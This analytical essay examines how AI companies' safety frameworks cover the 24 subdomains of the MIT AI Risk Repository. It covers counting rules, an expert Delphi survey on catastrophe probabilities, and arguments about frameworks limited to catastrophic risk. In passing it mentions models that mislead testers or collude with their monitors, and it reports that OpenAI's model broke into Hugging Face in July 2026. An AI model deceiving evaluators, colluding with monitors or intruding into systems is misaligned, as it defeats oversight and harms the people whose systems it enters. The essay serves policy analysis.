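**The company handles the risk in another document.** Persuasion is the clearest example. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that persuasion risks "will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework". It pointed to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as well as its limits on political use and its investigations into misuse. Readers can judge whether each of these is adequate.

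Other companies are vaguer. Anthropic writes that its "Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns", and Google refers to its wider responsibility practices. Neither says which document covers a particular risk. Someone who wants to know how Anthropic deals with overreliance would have to search the other documents without knowing whether any of them cover it.

**No single developer can control the risk.** Anthropic makes this argument about competition. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that approach in 2026, citing "a collective action problem". It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates the plans it expects to carry out itself from recommendations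 that would only work if the whole industry followed them.

The argument is reasonable for 6.4 and 6.5, since no company can stop a race or write the law by itself. But it explains Anthropic's conditional promises better than it would explain silence, because every developer controls its own part in the race and can make commitments about that part, as Anthropic has. Anthropic also requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the risk from other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Most frameworks have nothing comparable.

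Some of these risks are new to the literature. AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in both the repository's source documents and policy documents. The repository had no subdomain for multi-agent risks until April 2025, two months after Microsoft published its framework, so it would be odd to criticise Microsoft for omitting that category.

No company has given this reason, so it is only an inference, and it becomes less convincing each time a company revises its framework. Anthropic has updated its policy five times in 2026, and Google published its latest version a year after the repository added the subdomain. By then, both companies would almost certainly have known that interacting agents might cause problems. The frameworks may rarely address AI welfare for a different reason, since it concerns harm to AI systems and companies wrote these documents to prevent harm caused by AI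 systems.

Jobs and inequality (6.2) is the best example of a subdomain that companies leave out without giving a reason. Companies that define a threshold by whether AI could replace their own researchers have plainly considered what automation could do, yet neither Anthropic nor Google explains why its framework does not cover the effect on employment. They might answer that unemployment is not catastrophic as they define it, or that it is a matter for governments.

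These omissions are part of a wider weakness. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks, because they tended to work from "predefined categories". Google now describes a process for finding new risk areas, which draws on its internal lists of risks and on outside research, but it doesn't publish the risks it considered and rejected. More usefully, Anthropic has committed to stating the criteria it uses to decide which catastrophic risks to assess in its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months.

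## How much does the count depend on the rater's choices?

Two careful raters can report different coverage counts for the same safety framework. Defensible readings of version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework give counts from 2 to 8 out of 24. The spread comes from what a rater accepts as addressing a risk and from how the repository separates its categories.

### One document, several scores

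Coggins and colleagues published a rating for each subdomain, so anyone can recalculate their result. OpenAI scores 3 of 24 (12.5%) if only calls for evaluation count, and 6 of 24 (25%) if calls for research count too. Either rule is reasonable, depending on whether the reader wants to know which dangers OpenAI plans to test for or which it plans to look into at all.

Other rules give other totals:

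| Counting rule | Credited | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, with each tracked category placed in one subdomain only | 4.2, 7.2 | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Evaluation, as published | 4.2, 6.5, 7.2 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Several clear sentences about the risk | 4.2, 6.4, 7.1, 7.2 | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Evaluation or research, as published | 4.2, 6.4, 6.5, 7.1, 7.2, 7.3 | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Evaluation, research or safeguards, read generously | The same six, plus 2.2 and 7.6 | 8 of 24 (33%) |
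| Any evaluation within a domain | Domains 4, 6 and 7 | 3 of 7 (43%) |

The first rule is to place each risk in its single most relevant subdomain, as the repository's own coders did. Under this rule, AI self-improvement can't count toward both 6.5 and 7.2. It fits 7.2 better because that subdomain's definition mentions AI development.

The rule about clear sentences comes from the AGORA ratings of laws and policies, and *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* describes their standard for good coverage. Under this rule, governance failure (6.5) would probably lose its credit, because only one sentence, about oversight falling behind, supports it. Competitive dynamics (6.4) would gain full credit, because OpenAI spends several sentences on what it would do if a rival released a dangerous model. The total rises only from three to four, but just two of Coggins and colleagues'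 original three subdomains remain.

The generous rule adds subdomain 2.2 because OpenAI requires security controls for its more dangerous models, and subdomain 7.6 because OpenAI wants to study whether a model might collude with the systems that monitor it. Counting any mention of a risk could raise the total further, since even a sentence saying that the company handles the risk elsewhere would count.

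OpenAI's percentage is highest when the rater counts domains instead of subdomains, but that count is also the least informative. One evaluated risk is enough to earn credit for a whole domain, so a company could score 100% by evaluating only seven of the 24 subdomains. OpenAI gets credit for the socioeconomic and environmental domain only because of subdomain 6.5. Without it, OpenAI would score 2 of 7, or 29%.

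### Comparing OpenAI with the source documents

The source documents cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains (33%) and, according to Slattery and colleagues, 67% of the seven domains. OpenAI's evaluation scores are lower on both measures, at 12.5% of subdomains and 43% of domains.

The comparison is loose because naming a risk is much easier than committing to evaluate it. A source document gets credit for privacy if a single line lists "leaks of personal data" as a risk. Under the evaluation rule, a company has to say that it will test its models for such leaks. Testing takes staff and money, and it may produce results the company doesn't want.

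A fairer comparison would treat OpenAI's framework like the repository's source documents, from which the team copied out each listed risk and gave it one subdomain. OpenAI lists eight risks, three as tracked categories and five as research categories. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and nuclear and radiological weapons would all go into 4.2. Self-improvement would go into 7.2, and the four categories about models that escape control or mislead their testers would be divided between 7.1 and 7.2. A coder would therefore probably record 3 of the 24 subdomains, although they might find a few more in the surrounding text.

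Most of the gap between 3 and 8 remains even when naming a risk is enough for it to count. The strict evaluation rule makes OpenAI's score a little lower than it should be, but the score is low mainly because OpenAI's eight categories are closely related.

Documents with the same score can also cover different subdomains. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's overview of catastrophic risks covers 6 subdomains, and so does OpenAI if research is counted, but only four are the same. The overview's other two are large-scale disinformation and the concentration of power, while OpenAI's are dangerous capabilities and lack of robustness.

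### Categories of unequal size

The repository divides socioeconomic and environmental harms into six subdomains, which make up a quarter of the maximum score. It groups cyberattacks and every kind of weapon into one subdomain, 4.2, which makes up about 4%. A company that thoroughly evaluated its models for help with computer intrusions, nerve agents, engineered viruses and nuclear devices would therefore earn one point, while a company that wrote a paragraph each on jobs, art and data centres could earn three under a lenient rule.

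The list could easily have divided the risks differently. The table shows OpenAI's score on some alternative lists, using Coggins and colleagues' judgements and the same OpenAI document.

| List | Evaluation | Evaluation or research |
|---|---|---|
| The published 24 subdomains | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| 4.2 split into cyberattacks and weapons | 4 of 25 (16%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| 4.2 split into seven: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and autonomous weapons | 5 of 30 (17%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
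| All six socioeconomic and environmental subdomains merged | 3 of 19 (16%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| The seven-way split and the merger together | 5 of 25 (20%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| 7.1 and 7.2 merged | 3 of 23 (13%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |

The last row reverses the split the team made just before publication. Splitting a category can also lower a company's score. If the team had kept its draft subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, which OpenAI neither evaluates nor researches, the evaluation score would have been 3 of 25, or 12%.

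These changes matter more for ranking companies than for assessing OpenAI alone. Splitting 4.2 would raise the count for companies that cover many kinds of weapon, but not for a company that covers only malware. It would also change the average for the source documents, so someone would have to re-sort the weapons entries in the database before making any comparison.

A rater can also allow for the subdomains' unequal size by weighting each one by its share of the database. Slattery and colleagues report that the shares range from less than 1% of entries for AI welfare to 8% for toxic content and for lack of robustness. The three subdomains that OpenAI evaluates contain about 14% of the entries, and the six that it evaluates or researches contain about 30%, both a little higher than the unweighted figures. But the shares depend on how finely each author divided up a subject, so they are a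 poor guide to importance.

Stelling and colleagues avoid some of these problems by giving partial credit. Meta scores 25% on their criterion for covering the risks known from the literature. They credit it for covering cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and mark it down for leaving out nuclear and radiological risks, persuasion, loss of control, and AI research. Their list separates dangers that subdomain 4.2 combines. The score doesn't measure only breadth, though, because Meta also loses marks for not explaining how it chose its risks.

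### Counting the same test twice

Coggins and colleagues counted OpenAI's weapons and cyber tests only under subdomain 4.2, although the definition of 7.2 also names both capabilities. By their count, OpenAI evaluates one of the eight dangerous capabilities in the 7.2 definition. Counting the tests under both subdomains would raise that to three.

OpenAI's total is the same whether or not the rater lets the same material count toward more than one subdomain, because its self-improvement category gets credit for 7.2. Meta has no such category. Its framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and scams, which would count toward 4.2 and 4.3. It gets 7.2 as well only if the rater counts some of that material twice. A rater who allowed this for one company but not another would create a difference between their totals that is unrelated to their policies.

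When categories overlap, a rater can count an item once or twice but has to do the same throughout. Coggins and colleagues counted self-improvement twice but the weapons tests once. They describe the mapping in two sentences and don't explain how they handled overlaps.

### Would two raters agree?

Nobody has tested whether people outside the repository team apply the 24 subdomains in the same way. Slattery and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for a study with independent coders. They did check agreement when selecting documents; for example, two people separately screened a tenth of the full texts and agreed on all of them. But deciding whether to include a paper is simpler than choosing between subdomains 4.2 and 7.2, so those results provide little evidence that raters would agree on the categories.

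The team also had one person code each risk, with discussion where it seemed necessary, and acknowledges that having two people extract and code everything would have reduced the risk of bias and error. Single coding mostly affects the baseline. If the coder tended to put borderline risks into the same few subdomains, the source documents' average of 8 would be too low. A company's score depends on raters interpreting the definitions the same way, but not directly on those coding decisions.

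Evidence from related tasks suggests that two raters would sometimes disagree about which risks a framework covers. When Saeri and colleagues had people judge whether a short passage from a company document acknowledged any AI risk, Cohen's kappa for two people was as low as 0.43. Deciding which of the 24 risks a passage acknowledges is probably harder. Those coders had written rules to ignore generic phrases such as "privacy concerns" with no link to AI, product descriptions that mentioned no risk, and the views of outsiders, such as shareholder proposals.

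*LITMUS* (2026) produces "risk cards" that link uses of AI to categories such as the repository's subdomains. It reports satisfactory but not perfect agreement among people, and lower agreement (0.552) between people and an automated rater about which risks were relevant. One card assigns toxic content (1.2) to AI in transport because the training data probably include toxic material from public sources. People might disagree about whether that reasoning is far-fetched.

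Raters of safety frameworks might agree more than this, since they rate whole documents. One clear passage on biological weapons is enough to count 4.2 as covered, and a rater is unlikely to miss every such passage. Raters would be more likely to disagree about subdomains that depend on one sentence, as 6.5 does for OpenAI.

Any future test of agreement between raters would need a measure that allows for chance, because most boxes are empty. Suppose two raters each credit a company with three subdomains but have only two in common. They agree on 22 of the 24 boxes, or 92%, largely because both left the same 20 blank. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.62. Both raters' coverage counts are three, so a reader who saw only the totals would see no disagreement.

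Until someone runs such a test, a difference of one or two subdomains between companies is too small to support a ranking, because OpenAI's score shifts by that much when one rater changes their mind about self-improvement or competition.

### What is missing without severity

A coverage count gives every subdomain the same weight because the repository has no data on how likely or severe each risk is. During development, one expert reviewer suggested recording severity and probability because policymakers need them, but the team left this for future work. Seven of the source documents define risk as a combination of severity and probability.

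Weighting subdomains by importance could change a score substantially. If a rater thinks each of the three subdomains OpenAI evaluates matters seven times as much as each of the others, those three carry the same weight as the other 21 combined, and the evaluation score rises from 12.5% to 50%. If research also counts, six subdomains get credit, and giving each of them three times the weight of the others brings the score to 50%.

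Someone who worries mainly about pandemics might find a weight of seven too low. Someone who worries about harm that is already happening, such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs, might give those subdomains more weight, which would lower OpenAI's score. Giving every subdomain equal weight, as a coverage count does, is also a choice, and hardly anyone would argue that plagiarism software and engineered viruses deserve the same attention.

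The repository also leaves out how risks affect each other. Competition between developers (6.4) could lead a company to weaken its protections against biological weapons (4.2). Counting the two risks separately ignores this link, so a company with strong weapons safeguards and no plan for competitive pressure would lose only one point.

### Why the list is still useful

An open, fixed list shows what a company has left out. OpenAI doesn't list the risks its framework omits, and someone reading twenty pages about viruses and cyberattacks may not notice that privacy is missing. A rater using the 24 subdomains has to decide whether the framework covers privacy and record that decision. Because the list exists before the rater opens the document, the rater also has a harder time choosing categories that flatter or embarrass a particular company.

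Coggins and colleagues published all 24 ratings, most of the reasons for the higher ones, and the definitions they used, so others can check each decision. Without these details, critics could not have objected to the credit for 6.5, the uneven treatment of 7.2 or the unexplained rating for 7.3. If the paper had given only a single overall grade, they could have said only that it seemed too high or too low.

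Which subdomains are empty also varies much less than the percentage. Even the most generous rule in the first table leaves the same 16 empty. They include everything under discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and human-computer interaction, along with privacy, fraud, jobs and environmental harm. Redrawing subdomain 4.2 or changing the weights changes the score but doesn't fill any of them.

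A rater who also included OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, could credit part of subdomain 4.1 for manipulation, but 15 gaps would remain. Bengio and colleagues, who didn't use the repository's list, found much the same focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour across the industry.

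## How many of the 24 subdomains do experts think could lead to catastrophe?

Experts surveyed by the repository's own team gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. With modest safeguards, the number fell to five. The experts rated likelihood and severity, which the repository does not cover, so the survey helps show which gaps in a safety framework matter most. But its definition of catastrophe is broad, and some experts thought ordinary fraud losses would qualify.

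*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study. After each round of such a study, the organisers show the experts the group's anonymised answers and reasons, and each expert can then change their own. This lets the experts learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior. It also clears up disagreements that come only from misreading a question, though the experts need not end up agreeing.

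### Who took part

The team ran three rounds online, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings, other people's comments, and summaries that a language model helped write. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The team invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves. 214 people finished all three rounds.

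Of the members who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, and only five were from Africa or Latin America. Nine members worked for frontier AI companies.

For the severity questions, experts rated only the subdomains they said they knew about, so the number of experts varies by subdomain. There were 163 self-declared experts on lack of transparency, 120 on dangerous capabilities and 84 on weapons and cyberattacks, but only 34 on environmental harm.

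### What "catastrophic" meant

For each subdomain, the team asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years, according to MIT FutureTech's published wording. Experts divided 100 points among five levels. The team defined each level for ten areas of harm, four of which appear here.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
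| 1 Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | Small breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | None, but possibly severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
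| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The team calculated an average severity from the points. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic, which averages 2.55 on the five-point scale.

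Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their current practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The team deliberately left those efforts unspecified and acknowledges that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### The results

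The technology news site TechTarget reported that the experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. The paper's abstract has the same claim, but elsewhere in the paper Saeri and colleagues write "at least" 10%. The team's results page at MIT, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has both wordings.

Each figure is the average probability that experts gave, not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe. However, MIT's interactive chart, the *AI Priority Risk View*, labels its bars as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic".

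The table gives the main results, with 95% intervals where the paper's summary table includes them. Each interval estimates how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. The last column shows again how the twelve companies' safety frameworks treat each risk.

| Subdomain | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
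| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | Nearly all manage it |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | All manage at least part of it |
| 6.1 Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | Anthropic's, in part |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | None |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | Five address it |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | A few, mostly in part |
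| 6.5 Governance failure | About 14% | 10% or less | A few, in passing |
| 3.1 False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 10% or less | None |
| 6.2 Inequality and unemployment | Above 10% | 11% | None |

The 17% for environmental harm comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site that reported on the study. The figure of about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals is the estimate with mitigation plus the eight percentage points by which mitigation lowered it.

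Six subdomains fell below the 10% line under business as usual, at about 5% to 10%. AI welfare received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that experts consider it unimportant. None of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system, and several experts said they hadn't known how to answer. Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 by average severity.

The exact order of the subdomains is uncertain. The five with the highest average severity (7.2, 6.4, 4.2, 6.1 and 3.1) all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. False information (3.1) is one of them, but environmental harm, which is not, has a higher chance of catastrophe. The interval for false information's chance of catastrophe also extends below 10%, so another panel might have put it on the other side of that threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that small changes to the scale could also move subdomains across the threshold.

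These ratings could replace the equal weights in a coverage count. They would raise OpenAI's score because its framework covers the two highest-rated subdomains. But dangerous capabilities scored at most about four times as high as the lowest-rated subdomain, so the ratings don't support the weight of seven that would bring OpenAI's evaluation score to 50%. Someone could still defend a higher weight on other grounds. The top level of the scale runs from a million deaths to human extinction, and the experts' answers don't show which they had in mind.

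### What changed with mitigation

Average severity fell for all 24 subdomains, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, and only five stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe fell most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about ten percentage points each. It fell by only about five points for environmental harm, leaving it level with weapons and dangerous capabilities at 12%. The environmental harm estimate comes from the smallest group of experts in the study.

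Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the larger falls. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun, or the estimates for those risks may have had more room to fall because they started higher. The study can't show which of these explains the falls. The same people answered for both scenarios, and few would say that extra safeguards make things worse. One expert noticed that their estimates had moved by about five points and wondered how much of this came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

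Experts often blamed economic forces for the risks that stayed high. One called the concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are also well placed to collect its benefits. Another was more hopeful about competition and suggested that developers could set up a jointly owned insurer and police each other through it.

### How much the experts disagreed

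The experts mostly agreed that harm would be at least "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. According to Saeri and colleagues, disagreement was greater for risks with no historical precedent, including dangerous capabilities, power centralization, AI welfare and AI pursuing its own goals. The team tested for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not on how severe it is.

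The experts disagreed widely in their written comments. On AI pursuing its own goals, one expert expected that by 2030 models would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought a catastrophe "quite likely" without new safeguards. Others denied that AI systems have goals. On AI welfare, one was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but added that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might far exceed that caused by all factory farming.

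An average can hide this kind of split. For example, if 20 out of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 80% and the other 80 put it at 6%, the average would be about 21%. That is close to the figure for dangerous capabilities, but none of the experts gave that estimate.

The whole panel also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8% of the experts picked the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Power centralization was second with 23.5%, and disinformation and surveillance was third with 22.1%. Overreliance was eighth, far above its place in the severity ranking. This could be because the experts were now judging risks outside their own fields, or because the severity scale doesn't capture some of what worries them.

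### How the ranking compares with safety frameworks

Safety frameworks concentrate on the two subdomains with the highest figures. They largely leave out the other three whose figures stayed above 10% with mitigation: environmental harm, inequality and the concentration of power.

The experts held developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks. But one expert argued that a company selling a chatbot should not have to protect call-centre workers, since the call centre decides whether to replace them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards on models can't solve problems such as inequality and the concentration of power, which they say need competition policy, labour protections and other government action. A safety framework that omits these risks may therefore leave out serious risks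 that the developer could do little about alone.

### Who chose to answer

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and Saeri and colleagues list this as a limitation. Asking people to rate only their own specialities could add to the effect, because specialists have probably thought hard about the harm a risk in their field could do.

Many panel members, including Andrew Gamino-Cheong, whom TechTarget interviewed about the findings, are also among the paper's 188 authors. Readers can therefore see who many of the participants were, but few of those named are outside critics of the study. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, and two authors work there. The team states that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

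A copy of the team's summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, on the forum LessWrong had no comments at the time of the count in the team's post. The team printed the experts' objections in the paper's supplement, and these include some of the most useful criticism.

### Are the probabilities too high?

In studies of long-range forecasting, specialists have often given much higher probabilities to extreme events than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, a much higher threshold than the panel's, so the figures don't show that the panel was wrong.

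Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because an estimate ten times too high, such as 20% when the real chance is 2%, would pass the same test.

The question's format may also have raised the numbers. People who divide points among a fixed list of options tend towards an even split, which here would give catastrophe 20%. The panel did not simply split its points evenly, since that would give an average severity of 3 and the panel's top risks scored nearly 3.5. But an expert with no firm view could still have given catastrophe a large share of the points without meaning to predict one.

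The lowest levels of the scale were also hard to use. One expert gave no points to negligible harm from overreliance because a single lawyer who files a brief with invented cases could cost a client $10,000. Another ruled out minor harm from competitive dynamics because of a suicide linked to a chatbot. Harm from a technology that hundreds of millions of people use is almost certain to exceed "minor" within five years, so many experts in effect had only the top three levels to choose from.

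### Counting ordinary losses as catastrophe

The financial threshold causes the most difficulty. TechTarget said it was set high to push experts beyond familiar problems such as bias, but in several comments experts reached it by adding up familiar problems. One wrote that AI-related scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently spreading the $100 billion over five years. Comments on discrimination and cyberattacks used the same $20 billion figure.

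Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would reach $100 billion, even in a future where AI greatly benefited people. The same expert asked which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the scale doesn't cover. After testing, the team had raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, and this unintentionally left the gap.

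The question also didn't specify what to compare the harm with. An expert on unequal performance gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients couldn't get, it is unclear how many deaths the formula caused. An expert who counts all harm involving AI will give a higher figure than one who counts only the harm AI adds.

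### The same disaster in several subdomains

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities of the 18 risks. They didn't ask for a combined probability, and the risks are probably linked. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

The panel's two highest figures, for subdomains 4.2 and 7.2, may largely describe the same events. In its supplement, the team describes the 24 subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive, but it acknowledges in a note in the main paper that these two overlap.

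Experts also differed in how they rated risks that lead to other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms, such as unsafe releases. An expert on transparency gave that subdomain a low rating because the damage would be counted under other subdomains. The 18 subdomains rated above 10% could therefore represent far fewer separate routes to catastrophe.

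Saeri and colleagues describe 10% in a note as a reference point for comparison, "not an objective threshold". But in their discussion they argue that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite American dam safety guidelines. Engineers can estimate the chance of dam failure from records of past failures. The panel had no such records for most of these risks, so its figures are better suited to comparing subdomains than to deciding whether a risk exceeds a particular limit.

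### Do companies mean the same thing by catastrophe?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a lower threshold than the survey for deaths and a higher one for financial losses. An engineered virus that killed 50,000 people would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm but would be only "severe" on the survey's scale, one level below catastrophic. Scams that caused $100 billion in losses over five years would be catastrophic on the survey's scale but would fall short of the hundreds of billions that OpenAI requires.

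Permanent authoritarian rule counts as catastrophic in the survey even if nobody dies, but OpenAI's definition has no equivalent. OpenAI also excludes harm that existing tools could cause just as easily, while each expert in the survey decided how much of a harm to blame on AI. The threshold in OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework is lower still, and an incident that barely met it would be level 3 or 4 in the survey.

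The experts answered in late 2025, before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so some of them might now give different figures for cyberattacks.

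## Is the repository an unfair test of a framework written only for catastrophic risks?

An obvious defence for a company with a low coverage count is that it never set out to cover 24 kinds of risk. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to Coggins and colleagues, and nobody else seems to have made this argument in full in one place. But parts of it appear in companies' explanations of their frameworks and in the laws that refer to those frameworks.

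### The defence

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised frameworks "focused on severe risks", and that is what they wrote. A plan for stopping AI from helping someone make a virus shouldn't lose points for leaving out plagiarism, just as a building's fire plan shouldn't lose points for leaving out burglary.

OpenAI made a version of this argument when it stopped tracking persuasion. Stelling and colleagues quote it as saying that its framework belongs to a "wider safety stack". If so, an empty row in Coggins and colleagues' table may mean only that another part of the company deals with that risk.

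Lawmakers have drawn similar lines. California's SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve model behavior listed in the law. New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The four risks that every signatory of the European Union's code of practice must consider do not include privacy, discrimination or jobs. A company that wrote its framework for these laws could ask why an outside rater expects more than the lawmakers did.

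No company seems to have published the next two arguments, so they are reconstructions. The first is that a count of 24 boxes rewards a company for mentioning everything. A company could gain more by writing one sentence each on art, energy use and emotional dependence than by working for a year on detecting dangerous biology requests, because it already has its point for weapons. The second is that a long list may draw effort away from the worst dangers. Few people can judge whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon, and they have less time for this if their employer asks them to write about twenty other subjects.

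The repository's own team gives the defence some support. Slattery and colleagues suggested that a company document how it handles each relevant subdomain, so a company could decide that some are not relevant.

### How bad is catastrophic?

The American laws support a narrow scope, but their threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. Details collected by the Future of Life Institute show that companies' own thresholds also vary widely.

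| Law or company document | Harm it concerns |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework, for malicious use | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
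| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harm, with no figure |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most extreme harm, such as threats to humanity's existence, with no figure |

Suppose a model helps someone cause an accident at a chemical plant that kills 300 people. The death toll would be six times California's threshold, but the accident would fall short of what OpenAI calls severe harm. OpenAI wrote its second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, partly for such cases. Anthropic also has two documents, and it warns that "catastrophic risk" means something different in each. Its compliance document covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which have no entries of their own in the better-known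 policy.

The phrase "only catastrophic risks" doesn't determine which risks a framework should cover. A company that cites the law can reasonably expect raters to use the law's threshold, but not its own higher one.

The European code also requires signatories to look beyond its four named risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must use a structured process to draw up their own list of systemic risks, considering a model's capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk, and must always include the four named risks. The code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. A company that assessed only the four named risks would skip the part of the process designed to find others.

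The definition in the American laws does help the companies in one respect, because it requires a "single incident" and so leaves out harm that builds up across many separate users. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves before their suicides. Even if courts upheld more than 50 such claims, the deaths would probably not count as one incident.

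### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has explained in more detail than most developers how it chooses risks. It makes a capability a tracked category only if the risk meets five criteria. For each criterion, the right-hand column of the table gives an invented example of a danger that could fail it.

| Criterion | What OpenAI means by it | A danger it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can trace a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | A disaster that nobody has thought of |
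| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | A model that hides its abilities from testers |
| Severe | A plausible threat model leads to severe harm | An accident that kills 500 people |
| Net new | Existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker | An attack that the same group could already have carried out |
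| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it | A slow rise in unemployment that governments could reverse |

Coggins and colleagues object to three of these criteria, arguing that an AI capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable. They cite work by Bales and Kasirzadeh, who study how AI risks interact. The argument is one sentence long and is stronger against some criteria than others.

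This objection is most convincing against OpenAI's "measurable" criterion. OpenAI's research categories include dangers that it leaves untracked partly because it can't yet test for them rigorously. So the criterion separates the dangers OpenAI is ready to manage from those it isn't, and both groups may be equally bad. OpenAI can answer that it created the research categories for this reason. Meta's criteria influenced OpenAI's but don't include measurability. Its April 2026 framework requires only that a risk be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. In practice the difference may be small, because Meta treats a risk as plausible only if it can define a threat scenario that it can simulate.

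An old kind of harm can meet the "net new" criterion if AI makes it much cheaper or larger. Romance scams are old, but a model that let one person run 10,000 of them at once would allow something new. The same could be true of a model that let a government read every citizen's messages. The severity criterion is more likely to exclude fraud, since the losses would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

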